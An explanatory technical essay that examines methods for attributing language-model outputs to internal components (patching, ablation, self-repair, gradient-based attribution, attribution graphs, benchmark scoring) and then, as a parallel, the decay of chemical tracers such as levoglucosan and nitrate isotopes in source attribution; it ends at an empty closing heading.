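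Two simple circuits show the difference. Suppose heads P and Q each output 1 for the intact text and 0 for the damaged one.

| Circuit | Fall when P alone is removed from the intact run | Rise when P alone is restored in the damaged run |
|---|---|---|
| Output is the larger of P and Q | 0 | 1 |
| Output is the smaller of P and Q | 1 | 0 |

In the first circuit, either head alone can produce the output. Removing P doesn't change the output because Q still outputs 1, but restoring P brings back the whole output. In the second, the output requires both heads, so removing either one eliminates it and restoring only one doesn't bring it back. The small patching effects in Gemma-3-12B would therefore make more sense if the heads worked only in combination.

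People don't patch everything mainly because it takes too much compute. One run per text gives direct scores for all the heads, while patching needs another run for every head. Gema and colleagues put the difference at roughly a factor of 100 for these models.

### Self-repair

Ablation accounts for the processing in all later layers, but removing a component may cause later ones to change their outputs in ways that make up for the loss. Rushing and Nanda call this self-repair, and McGrath and colleagues named it the Hydra effect. As a result, a component can supply much of the output in an ordinary run yet have little effect when removed.

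In Rushing and Nanda's example, removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2. The 0.3 difference has at least three possible sources.

When an attention head is removed, a later head's contribution can rise by, say, 0.3 for two different reasons. The later head may be a backup that contributes nothing in the ordinary run and 0.3 once the first head is gone. Or it may have been erasing the first head's output, contributing −0.3 in the ordinary run and 0 after the removal because there is nothing left to subtract. Telling these cases apart requires looking at the later head's contribution in the ordinary run as well as the change.

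The distinction between erasure and self-repair matters for heads such as L0H2. If a head adds 1 to the output and the erasing heads take away 0.61, removing the first head lowers the output by only 0.39. This could look like 61% self-repair even though nothing has been repaired.

The third source is normalisation, which can compensate for a removed component even when no later head or MLP changes its output. Suppose the final residual stream is $(3, 4)$, the logit depends only on the first coordinate, and the model divides the vector by its length of 5. The logit is 0.6. A component that wrote $(1, 1)$ has a direct score of $1/5 = 0.2$ if the length is held fixed. Without the component, the vector is $(2, 3)$, its length is about 3.61, and the logit is about 0.555. The logit falls by only about 0.045 because the shorter vector is divided by a smaller number.

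#### Reading a small ablation effect

A small effect shows that the model can produce nearly the same output without that component, at least with the chosen stand-in. That is enough for someone who wants to remove the component to save computation, but not for someone trying to explain how the model produced the output. It can also badly mislead someone trying to disable a behaviour, because the behaviour continues if a backup component takes over.

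Further interventions can narrow down the explanation. Janiak and colleagues removed a component's output from the input of only one later head, which shows whether that head was responding to it. Restoring the component in a damaged run can reveal a role that a backup hides.

Removing several components at once can also expose backups. In the retrieval experiment with Qwen3-8B, ablating the top five heads lowered the overlap with the correct answers from 0.401 to 0.321, and ablating 50 lowered it to zero. Such a result shows that the group matters but not how much each head contributes, and some may contribute nothing. Testing every combination is infeasible for most models. Even GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs, and testing every pair would still miss a behaviour with two backups.

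## Gradient estimates and attribution graphs checked against interventions

Activation patching takes even more computation when researchers test the connections between components. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) count 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, uses gradients to estimate all the connections' individual effects at once.

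### A first-order estimate of patching

Suppose a component has the activation $z$ on the original prompt and $z'$ on an altered one. Let $M(z)$ be the quantity of interest, such as the difference between two logits, with every later layer free to respond to $z$. Activation patching measures $M(z') - M(z)$. Attribution patching replaces this with the first term of a Taylor series:

$$M(z') - M(z) \approx (z' - z) \cdot \nabla_z M(z)$$

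One forward pass on each prompt gives $z$ and $z'$ for every component, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. For a connection from component $u$ to a later component $v$, the score is $(z'_u - z_u) \cdot \nabla_v M$, where $\nabla_v$ is the gradient with respect to the input of $v$. The score covers only the part of $u$'s effect that passes through $v$.

A gradient estimate approximates each later layer by its slope at one point. It can therefore detect erasure that a direct score misses, but it works badly when a later layer's output has levelled off.

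### The capped output

Suppose a network outputs $\min(x_1 + x_2, 1)$ and both inputs equal 1. The sum is 2, which is above the cap of 1, so a small change to either input has no effect and both gradients are zero. Setting one input to its baseline of zero leaves a sum of 1, so the output is still 1. Setting both inputs to zero lowers the output to 0.

Attribution patching gives both inputs a score of zero, as activation patching would for each of them. It therefore approximates activation patching perfectly here, but activation patching itself misses the inputs' joint effect. The approximation is wrong for the flat function of Sundararajan and colleagues at a single input of 2.

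| Calculation | One input of 2 | Two inputs of 1 (score for each) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient estimate | 0 | 0 |
| Fall in output on removal | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 0.5 |

Integrated gradients corrects the estimate in the first case. In the second, the slope with respect to each input is 1 for the first half of the path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ and zero for the rest, so each input scores 0.5. These scores predict the effect of removing one input less accurately than the gradient estimate does, but they predict the effect of removing both more accurately.

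### Integrated gradients for connections

Hanna and colleagues combined the two methods. (Hanna also led the greater-than study.) They blend the token embeddings of the original prompt, $e$, with those of the altered prompt, $e'$, in $m$ steps, and average the gradient over the blends:

$$(z'_u - z_u) \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v M\Big(e' + \frac{k}{m}(e - e')\Big)$$

Blending the embeddings changes every component at once, so the slope for one component is an average over states in which its possible backups have also partly changed, as in the capped example.

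The formula multiplies the average gradient by the whole change in activation, which is exact only if the activation changes at a constant rate along the path. *Matryoshka attribution* points this out and tests the exact version, which multiplies the gradient by the change in activation at each step, and finds nearly the same results. An alternative that interpolates the activations themselves, one component at a time, performs about as well but becomes slower as models get deeper.

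Averaging also allows a more general measure of change. Researchers often want to know how far a patch moves the model's whole output distribution, measured by the KL divergence from the original distribution. At the original prompt this divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero and plain attribution patching scores every connection zero. The gradient is usually non-zero on the blended inputs used for averaging.

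Hanna and colleagues compared the methods on six tasks for GPT-2 small, such as making a verb agree with its subject and naming the country of a capital. For each task they used the scores to select circuits of 30 to 1,000 connections, or up to 2,000 if none of those was good enough. They then gave every other connection its activation from the altered prompt and measured how much of the model's performance remained. With $m = 5$, the circuits from integrated gradients were at least as faithful as those from plain attribution patching, and on many tasks more faithful. Circuits based on actual patching were sometimes more faithful than either.

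Both kinds of estimate selected mostly the same components that earlier researchers had found by intervention. Hanna and colleagues conclude that overlap with a known circuit is no substitute for testing faithfulness. A circuit can contain nearly all the right components and still fail because it lacks one connection that the rest depend on.

The path can also run between two settings of the model instead of two prompts. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained small add-on sets of weights to make choices for fictional characters, then scaled the add-ons' outputs from off to on. They computed one set of scores for making the choices and another for describing the preferences behind them. The two sets had an average cosine similarity of 0.34 in 32 models whose descriptions were accurate and 0.08 in 32 models whose descriptions were not. A comparison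 like this needs only the overall pattern of scores to be right, not each individual score.

### Changes to the backward pass

Attention's softmax levels off much like the capped output. Suppose a head compares two positions with attention scores of 5 and 0. The first position gets a weight of 0.993, and the slope of that weight with respect to its score is only 0.0066. Lowering the score to 0 reduces the weight by 0.493, to 0.5, but the linear estimate of that reduction is 5 × 0.0066, or 0.033.

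AtP*, a 2024 refinement of attribution patching, has a softmax rule designed for large changes like this. Edin, Csordás and colleagues (2025), in *GIM*, object that it ignores how the softmax shares out weight among positions. They show that this sharing produces a form of self-repair inside a single attention head. Let $s_j$ be the weight on position $j$ and $g_j$ the effect of that weight on the logit. The gradient with respect to the attention score $a_j$ is

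$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j\Big(g_j - \sum_k s_k g_k\Big)$$

where $z$ now stands for the logit. The sum is the weighted average of all the $g_k$. If every position with a substantial weight carries the same information, each $g_j$ equals the average and the gradient is zero. In their example, the weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the values are 1, 1 and 0. Removing either of the first two attention scores moves its weight to the other and leaves the output at 1. Removing both moves the weight to the third position and changes the output.

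To test whether this happens in practice, Edin and colleagues removed the two largest scores, separately and together, from attention vectors in which several positions contributed to the output. In Llama-3.2 1B, the joint effect was consistently larger than the sum of the separate effects. They measured the effects within the attention step so that later components could not compensate. The result therefore shows redundancy inside heads, but it doesn't measure how much the final logits would have changed.

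#### GIM's three changes

GIM leaves the forward pass alone and changes the gradient in three ways. It recomputes the softmax at a temperature of 2, which makes the weights more even. It treats the normalisation factor as a constant. It also halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two variables, following a rule from AttnLRP.

Suppose the attention scores are 4, 4 and 0, with values of 1, 1 and 0 again. The ordinary gradient for the first score is about 0.0045. At a temperature of 2, the third position gets more weight, so the cancellation is less complete and the gradient rises to about 0.015. This larger gradient doesn't correspond to any particular intervention. Lowering the first score to 0 reduces the output by 0.009, and lowering both of the first two scores to 0 reduces it by 0.32. Multiplying the modified gradient by the change of 4 gives 0.06, which matches neither the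 effect of lowering the first score alone nor half the effect of lowering both.

Edin and colleagues defend the larger score with Judea Pearl's example of a firing squad. If two soldiers fire at once and either shot would have killed the prisoner, both are responsible, although removing one shot would not have saved him. Edin and colleagues would give no credit to a component that becomes active only after another has been removed. This clearly answers the question that McGrath and colleagues left open about backups, but it is a decision about what a score should mean. It also means that removing one component at a time is the wrong way to test GIM.

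Their own tests, on seven language models and six text datasets, removed tokens or internal activations cumulatively, which can expose redundancy. On a fact-verification dataset with Llama-3.1 8B, comprehensiveness (higher is better) was 0.46 for gradient times input, 0.50 for integrated gradients, 0.65 for AttnLRP and 0.69 for GIM. With Qwen-2.5 1.5B, GIM scored 0.51 and AttnLRP 0.61. For internal activations in Llama-3.2 1B, GIM was clearly best in the early layers, while integrated gradients was slightly better in the middle and late ones.

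Much of the improvement came from the two changes that GIM borrowed. Adding the temperature helped further on most models but sometimes hurt on Qwen-2.5 1.5B, whose gradients were about a hundred times larger than the other models'. Edin and colleagues couldn't explain this and acknowledge that the temperature may help for reasons unrelated to self-repair.

#### Ratios in place of slopes

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) starts from the output vector of the predicted token and carries it backwards through the model. The method holds the activations fixed but includes the queries and keys that determine where each head attends. For an MLP's gates, it uses the ratio of a neuron's output to its input instead of the slope a gradient would use. In the capped example, the ratio is 1/2, so each input would score 0.5, the same as with integrated gradients but without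 the extra steps.

One test of the token scores on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct replaced either the highest-scoring tokens or all the others with zero vectors. On factual prompts, the method's combined score was 28.1, compared with 14.6 for integrated gradients. On questions about a passage, it was 74.8, compared with 61.6. But average attention weights, which leave out all later processing, reached 72.4 on the same questions. A good result on that dataset is therefore weak evidence that a method handles later layers correctly.

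### How the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark scores methods

Every group had tested its method on its own tasks, so *MIB: A Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a common test. The four tasks are working out which of two people receives something, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Not every model can do every task, so the benchmark uses 12 combinations of model and task. A private test set makes it harder to tune a method to the answers.

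A method ranks the model's components or connections, and the benchmark keeps the top fraction $k$, for ten values of $k$ from 0.1% to 100%. Everything else gets its activation from an altered prompt. If $m$ is the logit difference between the original prompt's answer and the altered prompt's answer, the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a network $N$ is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(N) - m(\emptyset)}$$

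with $\emptyset$ the network in which every activation comes from the altered prompt. A value of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the full network's logit difference. Two summary scores follow:

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well a circuit does the task, so higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far a circuit's behavior is from the full model's, so 0 is best.

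CPR and CMD can rank circuits in opposite orders when one component partly cancels another. In the worked example, components A, B and C write 2, −1.6 and 1, for an output of 1.4. A circuit of A and C, with B set to zero, outputs 3, so its faithfulness is about 2.1. C alone has a faithfulness of 0.71, which is much closer to 1. CPR therefore ranks the circuit of A and C higher, while CMD ranks C alone higher.

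#### Standings in September 2026

In September 2026, *Matryoshka attribution* reported first place on the benchmark's official leaderboard, with an average CPR of 5.6 on the private test set, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. At each training step, the method picks a random number of components to keep, blends the activations of the others towards those from the altered prompt, and adjusts the scores to preserve the original answer. The first step is, on average, equivalent to a weighted form of integrated gradients. Later steps depend on which other components the current scores keep, so the method can learn about combinations of components.

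The paper also compares methods for ranking whole components (attention heads and MLPs) on the benchmark's validation data. It adds a measure called compactness, which counts how often a circuit still favors the original answer and gives small circuits more weight.

| Method | Average CPR | Average compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Activation difference times gradient (I×G) | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Integrated gradients, 5 steps | 0.82 | 0.29 |
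| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| AttnLRP | 1.32 | 0.43 |
| GIM | 1.31 | 0.42 |
| Patching one component at a time | 1.15 | 0.41 |
| *Matryoshka attribution* | 2.06 | 0.48 |

Averaging gradients helps a lot, but the five steps that were enough for Hanna and colleagues on GPT-2 small were too few here, and thirty steps did no better than ten. GIM did much better than I×G but only matched AttnLRP, which lacks the temperature change. The paper treats attribution patching as another name for I×G, yet it also has a separate row labelled AtP, with scores between 0.77 and 0.95. The AtP* row differs from the AtP row by at most 0.03 on the eight combinations that have both, so the refinement made little difference on this test.

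Ten-step integrated gradients also beat actual patching, which it was meant to approximate. Removing one component at a time misses redundant components, as in the capped output. Restoring one component at a time performed about as poorly as a random ranking, presumably because it misses components that work only in combination.

#### What a high score means

An average CPR of 5.6 means that the circuits produce, on average, more than five times the full model's logit difference. They keep components that favour the right answer and leave out those that oppose it. CMD measures the average distance from 1, which can't be smaller than the distance of the average from 1, so the same circuits must have a CMD of at least about 4.6. A random ranking would have a CMD of about 0.75. The leading method was trained to increase the logit difference and did so, but its circuits poorly describe how the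 full model arrives at its output.

*Matryoshka attribution* acknowledges two flaws in CPR. Faithfulness has no upper limit, so a few very high values can hide low ones. Half of the area also comes from circuits that contain 50% to 100% of the model, and a random ranking gets about 0.25 just because the complete model has a faithfulness of 1. On compactness, which avoids both problems, the method barely beat ten-step integrated gradients.

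The ranking of methods can depend on the measure. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tested RelP, a form of relevance propagation, on five tasks with Llama 3.1. When RelP was used to rank connections, it had the best CMD on three tasks and the second best on the other two. When it was used to rank whole components, its average CPR was only 0.72. Because the two tests ranked different parts of the network, the measure may not be the only reason for the difference.

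The benchmark's organisers also ran a competition. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods helped, as did dropping components whose contribution was unstable. Such instability is worth checking for even when not building a circuit, since a component whose score changes sign from one prompt to the next has no single role in the task.

### Attribution graphs and replacement models

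Attribution graphs are meant to show what information components pass to each other on a single prompt, which a ranking of components leaves out. Each graph is a network of readable features with a number on each connection. The best-known version comes from *Circuit Tracing* (2025), by researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models.

The method first replaces the model's MLPs with a transcoder, a wide layer trained to reproduce the MLPs' outputs with only a few units active at a time. Each unit, or feature, responds to something people can often name, such as a mention of a particular country. In the cross-layer version, a feature takes its input at one layer and can add to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones. The resulting "replacement model" only approximates the original's behavior.

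For a given prompt, the researchers then make the replacement match exactly. They add an error node wherever the transcoder's output differs from the MLP's, containing whatever is missing. They also freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation factors at the values they had in the original run. With those fixed, the input to any feature $t$ is a plain sum over the earlier features:

$$\text{input}_t = \sum_s a_s w_{st} + \text{errors and constants}$$

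where $a_s$ is the activation of feature $s$ and $w_{st}$ is the total weight of the linear routes from $s$ to $t$. Each term $a_s w_{st}$ is the number on one connection of the graph.

#### The capped output as a graph

For positive inputs, a cap at 1 is the same as adding the inputs and then subtracting the excess:

$$\min(x_1 + x_2, 1) = x_1 + x_2 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

In a graph of this network, each input has a connection of 1 to the output and a connection of 1 to a cancelling feature, which subtracts 1 from the output. Adding up all the routes from one input gives 1 − 1 = 0, the same as the gradient, so the output of 1 is attributed to the constant in the cancelling feature. These totals are no better than attribution patching's, but the graph shows that both inputs raise the output and that the cancelling feature then lowers it.

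#### Changes that freezing hides

An attribution graph computed with frozen attention shows what information a head moved, but not why the head attended where it did. Suppose a head gives one position a weight of 0.9 and another 0.1, and their values, before weighting, add 1 and 0 to the logit. A feature at the first position affects only that position's key, which makes the head attend there. Without that feature, the weights would be 0.5 and 0.5, and the head's contribution would fall from 0.9 to 0.5. Yet in the frozen graph, the feature has no connection to the head's output.

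Freezing normalisation also leaves out the rescaling that partly makes up for a missing component. This can be reasonable. GIM freezes the same factor so that its scores reflect what each component contributed before anything compensated for its loss.

The graph also leaves out dormant backups, which are features that would become active if another were removed, because it includes only features that were active on the prompt. Error nodes, which stand for the part of an MLP's output that the features don't reproduce, are held constant too, although in the original model that part would change with the MLP's input. Tracing a route backward stops at an error node, because nobody knows what produced the error.

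The error nodes make the replacement model match the original on the prompt whether or not the graph is right, so evidence for the graph has to come from interventions on the original model. Researchers suppress or strengthen a feature by changing the original activations along its direction, recompute the later layers, and check whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts. A successful prediction supports the route they tested, but a failure is harder to interpret because the feature may be wrong or the attention patterns may have shifted.

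#### A measurement of the cost of freezing attention

Like the attribution graphs, RelP treats attention patterns and normalisation factors as constants, but it doesn't use a transcoder. Its rules are close to AttnLRP's except in attention. Letting the gradient through the queries and keys raised RelP's average CPR for whole components from 0.72 to 0.85. AttnLRP, which also halves the gradient at each multiplication, reached 1.32. Compactness was 0.26 for RelP, 0.29 for RelP with the gradient let through, and 0.43 for AttnLRP.

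You et al. found the opposite for input words in BERT, where holding the attention weights fixed brought the scores closer to the effect of leaving a word out. The difference between the tasks may explain the disagreement. To work out who receives the gift in a sentence, a model has to attend to the right name, so the components that direct attention are essential. Classifying the sentiment of a short review may depend much less on where each head attends. One benchmark is therefore not enough to estimate the error from freezing attention, which is likely to be largest for tasks that involve looking something up in the prompt.

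### Decomposing the weights instead

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) raises a more general objection to transcoders, which is that their features are hard to relate to the model's actual weights because a transcoder is a different kind of function from the layers it replaces. This makes it difficult to edit the model predictably or to know whether an explanation will hold on other kinds of text.

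Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^{T}$$

Each piece detects one direction in its input and writes one direction in its output. An extra term holds whatever the pieces leave out, so the pieces and this term add up to the original weights. Training minimizes the number of pieces each input needs. The pieces an input doesn't need must be removable in any combination, wholly or partly, without damaging the output. During training, the method searches for the combination of removals that does the most damage.

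This is a much stricter test than removing one component at a time. In the capped example, removing either input alone leaves the output unchanged, but removing both changes it, so the method would have to keep at least one. Since it also favors small sets, it might keep only one, and the choice between two identical inputs would be arbitrary. By the firing-squad argument, both should get credit. Requiring a small sufficient set is a good way to find a compact explanation, but not to divide responsibility among redundant components.

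VPD also applies to the matrices that produce queries and keys, so it can describe some of what a frozen attention pattern leaves out. Bushnaq and colleagues found pieces spread over several attention heads. One pair, a query piece and a key piece in the same layer, detects the word "it" followed by a verb such as "is". They also built attribution graphs between pieces for two behaviours: choosing a gendered possessive pronoun and closing a bracket.

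Bushnaq and colleagues report a better trade-off than transcoders between using few pieces and reproducing the model's output, and they changed how the model predicts emotions by editing its weights by hand. But their model has only four layers and 67 million parameters, less than a hundredth as many as Llama-3.1 8B. The connections in their graphs are still gradient attributions, which can be zero for the same reasons as in attribution patching. They also caution that explaining an attribution graph is not the same as explaining the computation.

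## Chemical tracers that change before they are measured

Environmental scientists often have to trace a sample to its sources. A filter on a city roof collects fine particles from kitchens, engines, power stations and burning fields. To estimate how much came from burning plants, chemists measure levoglucosan, a sugar-like molecule that forms when heat breaks down cellulose. Car engines don't produce it, so finding it on the filter is good evidence of plant smoke.

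To get an amount, one compares levoglucosan (Lev) with organic carbon (OC), the carbon in all the organic compounds on the filter:

$$\text{share of OC from burning} = \frac{(\mathrm{Lev}/\mathrm{OC})_{\text{air}}}{(\mathrm{Lev}/\mathrm{OC})_{\text{smoke}}}$$

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Underestimation of biomass burning contribution to PM2.5 due to its chemical degradation*, use a ratio of levoglucosan to organic carbon in smoke of 0.082, which comes from burning corn, wheat and rice straw in a chamber. If a filter holds 10 micrograms of organic carbon and 0.082 micrograms of levoglucosan, burning supplied 1 microgram of the organic carbon, or 10%.

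The smoke ratio is itself uncertain. The review *Saccharides as Particulate Matter Tracers of Biomass Burning* reports that hardwood smoke in fireplace tests contained 0.109 to 0.168 grams of levoglucosan per gram of organic carbon, while softwood smoke contained 0.052 to 0.095 grams.

The formula also assumes that no levoglucosan is lost before it is measured. If only a fraction $f$ survives while the organic carbon stays the same, the calculated share is $f$ times the true one.

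### How quickly levoglucosan disappears

Levoglucosan breaks down when exposed to hydroxyl radicals, which start much of the breakdown of pollutants in daylight. Chemists had long regarded it as stable, but in smog-chamber experiments published in 2010, smoke particles exposed to these radicals lost between about 20% and 90% of their levoglucosan, with greater losses at greater exposure. The researchers estimated its lifetime at 0.7 to 2.2 days under typical summer conditions.

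Levoglucosan decay depends strongly on temperature. In *Investigation of levoglucosan decay in wood smoke smog-chamber experiments*, Pratap, Bian and colleagues (2019) burned maple and tamarack in a stove and ran six experiments on the smoke between −8 and 10 °C. Only the warmest showed significant decay. In the cold, less levoglucosan evaporates, so less of it can react as a gas. Its vapour also sticks to the chamber walls, which can look like chemical decay. Pratap and colleagues therefore warn against applying lifetimes from a few experiments in one chamber to smoke in general.

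Outdoor measurements also point to rapid decay. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Rapid Levoglucosan Oxidation as a Key Process in Biomass Burning Aerosol Aging* that aircraft measurements of wildfire plumes in the western United States agreed with their laboratory rates.

*Impacts of Chemical Degradation on the Global Budget of Atmospheric Levoglucosan* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2021) simulates the whole atmosphere. In the model, fires and biofuels emit 3.8 million tonnes of levoglucosan a year, and reactions in water, such as in cloud droplets, destroy 2.9 million. The average lifetime is 1.8 days. The university's account of the work, *Researchers simulate impacts of chemical degradation on atmospheric levoglucosan* (Li, 2021), says it would be 7.3 days without chemical decay.

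Measurements show that levoglucosan falls sharply from sites near fires to remote ones, even relative to potassium, which is also in smoke but doesn't decay. The model reproduced this fall only when it included chemical decay. This is fairly strong evidence that levoglucosan decays in the air, because rain and settling should remove both substances at similar rates.

#### Decay rates in three Chinese cities

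Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Degradation of anhydro-saccharides and the driving factors in real atmospheric conditions*, used potassium in the same way to measure decay in Zibo, Changzhou and Hong Kong. They sampled the air every two hours in autumn and winter. Wind dilutes levoglucosan and potassium equally, so a fall in their ratio should reflect chemistry. With $C$ for levoglucosan and $K$ for potassium from burning,

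$$\ln\frac{C(t)}{K(t)} = \ln\frac{C(0)}{K(0)} - kt$$

where $k$ is the decay rate. Between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m. it averaged 0.10 per hour in Zibo and Hong Kong and 0.13 in Changzhou. After eight hours at these rates, 45% and 35% of the levoglucosan would remain.

These averages cover only the days on which the ratio fell in a roughly straight line, which were 31 of 67 in Zibo, 21 of 45 in Changzhou and 69 of 106 in Hong Kong. Zhou and colleagues argue that including the other days would make decay look too slow because fresh smoke hides it. That is a fair reason to exclude some of them, but days with little real decay would also tend to fail the straight-line test, and oxidant levels were higher on average on the days they kept. The rates are therefore probably too high for an average day.

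### The correction in Ho Chi Minh City

Tran, Fujii and colleagues (2026), in *Hardwood Burning as a Dominant Source of Fine Particulate Matter*, wanted to know what people were burning in Ho Chi Minh City. They analysed 32 daily samples from a rooftop, collected between October and December 2021. They couldn't measure the smoke before it aged, so they estimated the loss using a formula derived from the global model:

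$$x = 0.18 \times \frac{\mathrm{Lev}}{\mathrm{K}} + 0.08$$

Here $x$ is the fraction of levoglucosan that survived, and K is the potassium from burning. The average ratio of levoglucosan to potassium was 0.21, which gives

$$x = 0.18 \times 0.21 + 0.08 \approx 0.12$$

So an estimated 88% had disappeared. Dividing the measured average of 210 nanograms per cubic metre by the remaining fraction, 0.12, gives an original average of 1,750. Tran and colleagues corrected each sample separately and got an average of 1,766.

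The correction also changed the inferred source of the smoke. A ratio of 0.21 is typical of burning crop residue and grass, and an earlier poster with data from the same city and year, *A comprehensive study of PM2.5 characterization in Ho Chi Minh City*, had named crop residues, leaves and grass as sources. The corrected ratio of 1.76 is typical of hardwood. Tran and colleagues conclude that the smoke came mainly from hardwood and hardwood charcoal, which people in the city use for cooking. Osaka Metropolitan University's *Substantial atmospheric loss of levoglucosan* (2026) warns that ignoring the loss could lead cities to spend money on the wrong sources.

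#### Problems with the estimate

The formula can't tell aged hardwood smoke from fresh straw smoke. If $r$ is the measured ratio of levoglucosan to potassium, the corrected ratio is

$$\frac{r}{0.18\,r + 0.08}$$

which depends on nothing but $r$. Suppose smoke from a straw fire reaches the filter within minutes, with a ratio of 0.21 and no loss at all. The formula still puts the loss at 88% and raises the ratio to about 1.8, so the straw appears to be hardwood. The formula may work on average across the world, but it can't decide between these two fuels at one site.

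The corrected amount is also hard to reconcile with the carbon on the filters. At the fireplace yields for hardwood, 1,766 nanograms of levoglucosan would come with 10.5 to 16.2 micrograms of organic carbon, but the filters averaged 8.1 micrograms from all sources, including traffic. Either the correction is too large, or the local fuel releases more levoglucosan per gram of carbon, or much of the organic carbon had also disappeared. Tran and colleagues consider the corrected ratio of carbon to levoglucosan, 4.5, consistent with hardwood because it lies within a published range of 6.9 ± 4.0.

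Another difficulty is that an 88% loss takes about 16 hours of daylight at Changzhou's average rate. Even at 0.55 per hour, the fastest rate on any single day in the three Chinese cities, it takes almost four hours. Decay may well be faster in Ho Chi Minh City, which is hotter and more humid, but smoke from nearby kitchens would often reach a rooftop sooner than that.

The conclusion that the fuel was hardwood therefore depends mostly on other evidence. Wind trajectories pointed to sources in the city and to its north and northeast, not to the rice fields of the Mekong Delta. In a neighbouring province, farmers burned only about 28% of the straw from that season's crop. Street vendors and restaurants often cook over charcoal, most of it made from hardwood. This evidence makes the conclusion plausible, but it doesn't show that 88% of the levoglucosan had decayed.

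The same formula also raised burning's estimated share of organic carbon in Lin'an, eastern China, from 2.3–5.6% to 14–33%. In Changzhou, Li and colleagues estimated that 87% of the levoglucosan had disappeared and raised the estimated share from 9.3% to 24.2%. However, their equations imply a much larger increase, because dividing by the surviving fraction, 0.13, multiplies the share by 7.7.

### Markers that decay at different rates

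If two markers from the same fire lose the same fraction, their ratio stays the same. Their amounts make the fire look smaller than it was, but the ratio still identifies the fuel. If one marker decays faster than the other, the ratio changes and can fall in the range of a different fuel.

Chemists often compare levoglucosan with mannosan, a similar molecule that forms from hemicellulose, another part of plant cell walls. Zhou and colleagues give typical levoglucosan-to-mannosan ratios of 3 to 10 for softwood, 15 to 25 for hardwood and above 40 for crop straw. In Ho Chi Minh City the ratio was 16.7.

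Tran and colleagues assumed that both markers decay equally fast, although they cite measurements in which mannosan decayed 34% faster. They say that the assumption may make the ratio too low. In fact it would make it too high, because a faster loss of mannosan shrinks the denominator. If mannosan decays $c$ times as fast as levoglucosan, and 12% of the levoglucosan survives, then the surviving fraction of mannosan is $0.12^c$ and

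$$\text{original ratio} = 16.7 \times \frac{0.12^{c}}{0.12}$$

The average rates from the three Chinese cities give quite different answers:

| City | $c$ | Mannosan surviving | Original ratio | Fuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zibo | 0.9 | 15% | 20.6 | Hardwood |
| Changzhou | 1.0 | 12% | 16.7 | Hardwood |
| Hong Kong | 1.4 | 5% | 7.2 | Softwood |

The calculation assumes the 88% loss that Tran and colleagues estimate, and a smaller loss would shift the ratio less. If the loss is that large, the ratio can't confirm that people in Ho Chi Minh City burn hardwood unless we know how fast mannosan decays there, but this doesn't mean that they burn softwood.

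### Nitrate and the Rayleigh formula

Scientists can estimate how much of a tracer has been lost by measuring the isotopes in what remains. Isotopes of an element differ in mass, and molecules with heavier isotopes often react slightly more slowly. The remaining material therefore becomes richer in the heavy isotope as the reaction proceeds. Scientists have used this method to study the decay of levoglucosan, but its use for nitrate in groundwater is more familiar.

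Nitrate can come from fertiliser, manure or soil, and these sources differ in their ratio of nitrogen-15 to nitrogen-14. Researchers express the ratio as $\delta$, the difference from a standard in parts per thousand (‰). Nitrate from manure usually has a higher $\delta$ than nitrate from synthetic fertiliser. But where oxygen is low, bacteria turn nitrate into nitrogen gases (denitrification). They use up the lighter nitrate slightly faster, which raises the $\delta$ of the rest.

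The Rayleigh formula describes the change. If $R_0$ is the original isotope ratio and $f$ is the fraction of nitrate that remains,

$$R = R_0\, f^{\alpha - 1}, \qquad \text{or approximately} \qquad \delta = \delta_0 + \varepsilon \ln f$$

Here $\alpha$ is the heavy isotope's reaction rate divided by the light one's, and $\varepsilon = 1000(\alpha - 1)$ is the enrichment factor. Suppose fertiliser nitrate starts at 2‰, $\varepsilon$ is −10‰, and bacteria consume three-quarters of the nitrate. Then

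$$\delta = 2 - 10 \ln 0.25 \approx 16$$

A value of 16‰ is typical of manure, so someone who ignored denitrification would probably blame the wrong farm.

Anyone who knows the starting value and the enrichment factor can rearrange the formula to calculate how much nitrate has disappeared. However, denitrification can give fertiliser nitrate the same nitrogen isotope value as fresh nitrate from manure. Researchers often measure oxygen isotopes as well, because denitrification raises both values together.

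The enrichment factor varies with the reaction rate, even within one field. In the example, $\delta$ rose by about 14‰, so 25% of the nitrate remains if $\varepsilon$ is −10‰ but 50% if it is −20‰. At two livestock feeding operations in Alberta, researchers accounted for this variation by repeating the calculation many times with different plausible values. They also measured chloride, which bacteria don't consume, to distinguish denitrification from dilution.

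Mixing causes a further error. Suppose two equal volumes of water start with the same nitrate concentration and $\delta$, and one loses no nitrate while the other loses 90%. Once mixed, they have lost 45% of their nitrate overall. Most of the remaining nitrate comes from the unaltered water, so with $\varepsilon = -10$‰ the average $\delta$ rises by only 2.1‰, and the formula gives a loss of 19%.

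### Checking a corrected result

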